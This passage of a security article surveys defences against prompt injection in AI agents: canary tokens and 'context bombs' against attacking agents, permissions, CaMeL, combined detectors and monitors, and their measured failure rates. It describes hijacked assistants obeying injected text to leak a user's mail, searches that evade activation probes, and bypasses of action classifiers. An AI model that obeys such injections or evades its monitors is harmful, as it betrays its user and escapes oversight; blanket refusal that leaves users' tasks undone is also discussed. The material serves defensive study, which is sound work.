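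The same conditions held outside a laboratory when a decoy key exposed an intrusion at Grafana Labs. The company says it has deployed tens of thousands of such tokens, which improved the odds that a theft would include one. The key arrived intact because a damaged key is useless to the thief. Thinkst was monitoring the Amazon account behind the key, and the alert went straight to a channel that the security team reads.

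The alarm didn't prevent the theft of secrets, which affected five public repositories, but it gave the company a chance to replace the exposed credentials before they led to anything worse. The attacker had also deleted records of the intrusion from GitHub to hide it. Such deletions can delay an investigation that depends on those records, but they couldn't affect this alarm, which was based on Amazon's records of the key.

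Grafana Labs warns that it would miss alerts if its monitoring system failed, and recommends setting off a few tokens on purpose to check that the alerts arrive. The incident is also a single success, reported by the company itself. If a thief never touched a decoy, there would be no detection to report.

### Decoys against AI intruders

Tracebit, which sells decoys, has tested whether its own product also catches attackers who use AI agents. It describes such agents as an existential threat to its business. The agents in these tests work for an intruder from the start, using a stolen login to search a company's systems for anything useful. The office worker's assistant, by contrast, works for her until an injection diverts it, usually towards one particular task.

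Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) covers 152 runs with five models in a simulated company account on Amazon's cloud. The account had about 300 resources and ten deliberate routes of attack. In some runs it also contained a decoy secret whose value was a "context bomb", a short prompt injection that the defender plants to make the attacker's model refuse to continue. With the decoy, the share of runs in which the agent completed at least one route fell from 91% to 15%, and the share in which it gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%.

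According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, the canary alerts fired in all cases. Tracebit makes the narrower claim that no agent completed a route without setting off an alert. The comparison runs contained no canaries, so this claim can apply only to the runs that did. If those were about half of the 152, roughly 11 of them involved a completed route. Even if all 11 set off an alert, the true rate of completing a route without one could be as high as 24%. The study also told the agents to explore the whole account, which made them more likely to find a canary than an intruder who knew what to look for.

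An earlier Tracebit study of 951 runs with ten models, reported by Brucato (2026) in *Webinar*, gives a better idea of timing. In 95.9% of the runs in which the agent gained administrator access, a canary gave a warning beforehand, with a median lead of eight minutes over the first critical action. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, calls eight minutes uncomfortably short for noticing, understanding and containing an attack. Someone who gets the alert outside working hours may well need longer.

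Newer results suggest that the margin can be even smaller. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), the comparison runs contained ordinary canaries, but the agents still achieved at least one of their goals in 70 of 71 runs, and in 41 of them within five minutes. Nobody was responding to the alerts, so these results show how little a canary achieves without quick action, not that the canaries failed to detect anything.

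Agents may also learn to avoid decoys. In the October study, a fake security report labelled real targets as canaries, and some agents believed it and left those targets alone. Among four of the models, runs that achieved a goal fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. These agents avoid anything they take for a canary, so an agent that could recognise real canaries would presumably avoid those too. Tracebit says that AI attackers can spot decoys that don't match their surroundings, such as a credential that nobody has used for six months, and it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

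None of these rates apply to a hijacked assistant. An intruder's agent finds decoys because it searches widely, whereas an injection that asks for last month's mail gives the assistant no reason to open a decoy password. A context bomb could also stop the office worker's assistant during a legitimate search. Tracebit suggests that a company could avoid this by choosing text that affects only models it doesn't use. But that text wouldn't stop a hijacked assistant, because the assistant runs on a model the company does use.

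## Detection as one layer among several

A canary token triggers an alert only after data has begun to leak, and a classifier misses some of the attacks that cause leaks. Operators therefore combine detection with other controls, so that if one fails, another may still stop the attack. Security engineers call this defence in depth.

Some controls recognise attacks, including classifiers, LLM judges, probes, canary tokens and, in a sense, models that have learned to ignore injected instructions. Other controls limit what a successful attack can do, and they work even if nobody notices the attack. For example, if the office worker's assistant has no tool for sending email, the stranger's passage can't make it email her messages to anyone, however well the stranger wrote it.

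### Permissions and approval

Permissions determine which tools, files and network addresses an agent can use. The office worker asked only about her day, so the assistant needs to read her calendar and perhaps her mailbox, but not to send anything. Coarse permissions still leave gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on protecting company systems, points out that if an agent may send email at all, an injection can leak data in a plausible-looking email. Allowing only colleagues as recipients would prevent most such leaks, but then she couldn't use the assistant to write to clients.

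David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends a user an invitation can't read her mailbox or send mail in her name, so her assistant shouldn't be able to either once it has read the invitation. The rule is simple but hard to apply to email, because almost every inbox contains mail from strangers, and an assistant that followed the rule strictly could do very little there.

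Approval makes the agent ask a person before it takes a consequential action, such as a payment. This limits an attack only if the person recognises that something is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding assistant. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

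In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding assistant's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may pay more attention when the assistant asks rarely and about something they can judge. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with a classifier. Still, the decline over a session fits Axelsson's expectation that people stop caring about alarms that are nearly always false.

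Fixed rules can also contain mistakes. Willison (2026) describes a rule that let Claude's web tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. This should have stopped the tool from sending data out in an invented address. A researcher found that the rule also allowed links on pages the tool had already fetched, and used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed that permission, which closed the route however an attack was worded. Retraining a classifier on a missed attack does not guarantee that it will catch the same attack in different words.

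### CaMeL and the flow of untrusted data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts where untrusted data may go. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that specifies which tools to call, in what order, and where each result should go. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a detail from untrusted text, such as a meeting time, a second language model extracts it. This quarantined model has no tools and can't send instructions back to the planner.

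The interpreter stores each value with its capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call.

To answer the office worker's question about her day, the program would read the calendar, have the quarantined model summarise it, and display the summary. The stranger's passage reaches only the quarantined model. The program has no step that sends email, so the passage can't make it send any.

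Separating the two models isn't always enough. Willison gives an example from a paper on secure designs for agents, in which a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to her boss. The plan fixes the recipient before anything reads the calendar, so an injected passage could corrupt the body of the email but not redirect it. If she instead asked the assistant to send her notes to the organiser of her two o'clock meeting, it would take the address from the invitation. The plan would still match her request, but a stranger may have supplied the address. CaMeL would record that the address came from an invitation and that only her colleagues may read the notes, so a policy could block the email whether or not the invitation looked suspicious.

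An injection can still alter the answer. The quarantined model might falsely tell the user that her two o'clock meeting has moved to Thursday, and no policy on tool calls would block that reply. Open-ended requests such as "Deal with my inbox" are also a problem, because the right steps depend on messages that the planner isn't supposed to read. Someone also has to write policies that block theft without blocking ordinary work.

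*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with five fixed types of attack. When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time without a defence and 1.7% of the time with CaMeL. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 61.9% to 57.7%. On a second small model it rose by one percentage point, so any loss in ordinary use was modest on these tasks. In the few attacks that still succeeded, the attacker may only have had to change a value in a permitted call. The planner can also revise its program after an error, which might give untrusted text some influence over the plan.

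### What a second detector adds

An operator who finds limits like these too restrictive may prefer to add another detector. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and the system acts if either one raises a flag. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks if their errors are independent, but if they miss the same attacks, the total stays at 20% because the second detector catches no additional ones.

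In general, for two detectors with the same miss rate *m*, the share of attacks that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With *m* = 20% and a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 12%.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 1% |
| Either flags, independent errors | 4% | 1.99% |
| Either flags, errors on the same texts | 20% | 1% |
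| Either flags, same misses, independent false alarms | 20% | 1.99% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 36% | 0.01% |

The fourth row is the worrying case, because the second detector adds false alarms without any benefit. A fair comparison must also account for the extra false alarms. The pair should catch more attacks than a single detector does when the operator lowers its threshold until it flags 2% of harmless texts.

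Requiring both detectors to flag a text may suit alerts that a person has to read. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 39% of such alerts would be real, compared with 0.5% if either detector alone could raise one. These figures hold only if the detectors' false alarms are independent, but many detectors raise false alarms on the same kinds of text, such as questions about security.

In Anthropic's study, a classifier and human testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The classifier, which reviews each action the coding assistant is about to take, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 143, only six of which the classifier had missed. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were independent. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5.2% of those it missed, so the missed commands were apparently harder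 for people to catch as well. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Detectors that overlap on ordinary attacks may not overlap when an attacker targets one of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (September 2026), using the ProtectAI text classifier and a probe on the activations of Qwen3-4B. An automated search with full access to the model altered injections to lower the probe's score while the model still complied with them. At a 5% false-positive rate, the share of injections the probe caught fell from 100% to 47.5%, while the text classifier's share fell from 62.5% to 60.0%.

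After the attack, the probe missed 52.5% of the texts and the classifier missed 40%. If those misses were independent, 21% of the texts would evade both. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 40%, because the results don't show which texts each detector missed. Even at 40%, the pair would miss fewer attacked texts than the probe alone, but it would also raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless texts.

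This is encouraging for operators who combine detectors that rely on different evidence. But the attacker tried to evade only the probe, and one who knew about both detectors could search for texts that evade both. The test also covered only one small model. Wen and colleagues treat the probe as a complementary signal, not a standalone defence.

Shared failure is a particular concern when an LLM judge resembles the model it guards. Both process the same passage and follow instructions, so if they come from the same family, an injection that one treats as an ordinary request may well be treated the same way by the other. An early post in Willison's series *Prompt injection* is titled "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI". The argument that similar models share weaknesses is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often they fail together.

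Some detectors' designs reduce the problem. AlignmentCheck doesn't receive tool outputs, so a passage in the calendar can't reach it directly, even if the same model serves as both the agent and the detector. For known-answer detection, similarity between the two models should help, because the method raises an alarm when a text diverts the detection model, and a similar model is more likely to be diverted by the same texts. Using different kinds of model doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, since the guarded model and a classifier may both rely on recognising familiar attacks.

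### What to do after a flag

The cost of acting on a flag depends on the response.

| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole text | Removes the attack and the useful data around it | The agent loses data it needs |
| Remove the suspect passage | Keeps the rest, if the detector found the whole attack | The text loses a passage |
| Warn the model | The model may resist, or may still comply | The model may be too cautious |
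| Ask a person | Works if the person recognises the attack | Interrupts someone and makes the next prompt easier to ignore |
| Log it | The attack continues, but leaves a record | Costs almost nothing until someone reads the log |

He et al. measured what is lost by dropping the whole text. The next table shows their results on Qwen3-4B under one type of attack, tested on 420 pairs of user and attacker tasks. The classifier they call PromptGuard is probably Meta's Prompt Guard 2, since they cite the LlamaFirewall paper for it.

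| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | 1.43% | 30.95% | 63.92% |
| *DataSentinel* | 30.24% | 25.00% | 57.73% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard reduced the number of successful attacks from 194 to one, but the agent finished only 68 of the users' tasks, half as many as with no defence. The detectors in this test discarded every flagged output, including the data the agent needed. This result would suit an attacker who only wanted to stop people from working. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about blanket refusal, which can reduce successful attacks while leaving the user's task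 undone.

The loss in completed tasks came from dropping outputs that PromptGuard had correctly flagged as containing injections. With no attack, the agent with PromptGuard finished slightly more tasks than the undefended one. If only 1 in 10,000 outputs contains an injection, users will rarely notice the lost tasks, but a company that someone is deliberately trying to disrupt would notice them quickly. Protection also varied by attack type, and under another of the five types, 31.2% of attacks succeeded despite PromptGuard.

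PIGuard did not reduce the agent's completed tasks here when there was no attack, which is surprising because Nasr and colleagues found that it cut an agent's completed AgentDojo tasks by about half. The agents ran on different models, and the software may have formatted the tool outputs differently or responded differently to flags. A figure for a detector's effect on usefulness describes the detector together with the rest of the system it was tested in.

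PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own method, avoids the problem by training the agent itself. The agent learns to check whether each tool output contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It can then ignore the stranger's passage and still use the meeting times next to it. A search that could revise each attack up to 248 times still succeeded in 2.5% to 10% of 40 scenarios, depending on which of the three trained models it targeted.

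Software can also remove only the suspect passage. In an example from *AutoDojo* (2026), a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill that contains an injection. PIGuard scores each sentence separately, and the system removes the injected block. The rest of the bill is harmless but gives the agent nothing to act on. Removal therefore helps only when useful content remains, as the genuine meetings would in the office worker's calendar. It also requires the detector to find where the attack starts and ends, while dropping the whole text only requires detecting that it contains an attack.

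Anthropic's browser assistant uses a milder response. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, when a probe flags content, the system warns the model to treat it with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user before acting. A separate classifier then compares each action with the user's request. A false alarm does little harm, so the operator can set a lower threshold. The check on actions matters because the warning is only advice to the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

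Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command, so asking a person for approval makes most sense for a few irreversible actions. The question should show what is about to happen. The office worker has a fair chance of catching an attack if she is asked "Send 214 messages to this outside address?", but she is likely to click through "This calendar may contain an injection. Continue?"

Logging does not stop an attack, but it can reveal an attacker who is still refining one. An operator can also change the response as flags accumulate. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. For the office worker's assistant, a flag on the calendar might switch off outgoing email for the rest of the task. She would still get her list of meetings, so a false alarm would not affect her if she only wanted to read it.

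### Could detection be the main defence?

The usual argument against relying on detection is that attackers can try again after a failure, any detector with a tolerable false-positive rate misses some attacks, and a single success may be enough to cause serious harm. An attacker will therefore eventually get through and cause that harm unless something other than the detector limits it.

Retrying is harder in practice than in most experiments, because a real attacker gets little feedback. A provider can also ban an account that keeps submitting direct injections. Willison reports a public challenge in which people sent an email assistant about 6,000 messages trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules and no special detector. Google suspended an account because of the volume of mail.

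By the 3/*n* rule, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below 0.05% per attempt, but only for similar attempts. Willison says these failures provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The setting also matters a great deal, since attackers broke through in most graphical-interface scenarios within 200 attempts on the same model. Account bans do little against indirect injection, because the attacker needs no account with the AI provider and can get a new email address for free. Limited feedback slows attackers down but doesn't stop them from adapting, particularly when they can rehearse on their own copy of a product.

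The premise about misses is weaker for a detector fitted to one application. A general classifier must handle every kind of harmless text, so it needs a high threshold. A detector for a recipe assistant or an expenses tool screens a narrow range of texts, so its developer can train it on that range and choose a stricter rule. Jia and colleagues' detector had error rates of a few percent at most on simulated agents similar to those in its training data.

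A few percent is still more than zero, and those tests didn't include an attacker who adapted to the detector. An application narrow enough for an excellent detector is also often narrow enough for a fixed rule. If an expenses tool only needs to pay employees, for example, a list of permitted accounts blocks payments to anyone else without having to detect an attack. Detection fitted to one application is most useful when the operator knows what normal traffic looks like but can't list everything the agent may do.

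How much harm one successful injection can do depends on what the agent can access. If an assistant only summarises public web pages, an injection may produce a bad summary, which is annoying and occasionally harmful, but the user can check the page. For an agent with so little access, a detector that stops most attacks may be enough. An assistant that can read a whole mailbox and send email needs more protection, because one successful attack can expose years of correspondence.

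This objection is correct, but it doesn't really favour detection, because it relies on something other than the detector having already limited the damage. The argument therefore holds only for agents that combine strangers' text with private data or the power to act. People often disagree about detection because they expect different kinds of agents to be used.

### Cheap filtering and false assurance

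Filtering with a small classifier adds little delay. In He and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard added 0.7 to 1.1 seconds to a task, while *DataSentinel* added 12 to 39 seconds. A small classifier can remove many of the crude, explicit injections that make up most of what researchers have found on real websites. It can also alert an operator to an attempted attack, which a permission that silently blocks the attack won't do unless it keeps a log.

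Developers can update detectors quickly. Apollo Research, a UK safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate across the test attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Redesigning the agent's permissions would probably have taken longer and disrupted more users.

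Detection may also be the only layer available for problems CaMeL handles badly, such as open-ended requests and distorted summaries. Willison concedes that secure designs such as CaMeL don't help people who assemble agents from other companies' tools. He advises them to avoid combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out, which rules out much of what they want agents for.

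Checks on actions can make a vulnerable model considerably safer. Anthropic commissioned outside researchers at Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when its coding agent had full access, and 5.8% of the time with an automatic reviewer. The checks had little room to help Anthropic's own latest models, where the average attack success rate was 0.09% without them and zero with them.

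Willison objects to products sold as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". Someone attacking a website can send thousands of requests automatically, so a filter that misses one in twenty will eventually let an attack through.

The comparison with web security is a little unfair. Web developers can demand nearly 100% protection because parameterised queries offer it, but language models have no comparable internal defence. A 95% detection rate is a large improvement over having no filter. Permissions and data-flow restrictions are also available, though, so Willison's grade makes sense as a warning against buying a filter in place of them.

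False assurance from a detector can increase expected damage, which is the number of attacks times the share that succeed times the damage per success. If a detector cuts the share that succeed to a fifth of what it was, but the operator feels safe enough to give the agent access that makes each success ten times as damaging, expected damage doubles. In EchoLeak (2025), researchers demonstrated a data leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot that the product's injection classifier did not stop. Willison observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this kind that he has collected, usually by closing the route the data could leave by.

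A detector's contribution can also shrink as attacks improve. In Anthropic's browser test of November 2025, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 by more than four fifths. On a newer test with stronger attacks from professional testers, the best safeguards from that month cut the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in more than the attacks. With Anthropic's current probes and action classifier, no attack in the newer test succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 3.8% without them. That result doesn't show how well these safeguards will work against attacks that people later design to defeat them.

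Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges. He wants designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, because no product can remove all the risk. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

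Anthropic gives recognition a larger role. It trains its models against known attacks, scans incoming content and checks outgoing actions, and it trusts the combination enough to let agents act without asking. But in November 2025 the company wrote that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". In a later article, it wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI has also acknowledged, according to The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

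Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Later in August 2026, he described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it defeats auto mode 80% of the time. Willison later agreed that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed instructions from the attacker's page. In a few runs, the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's attempt. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.
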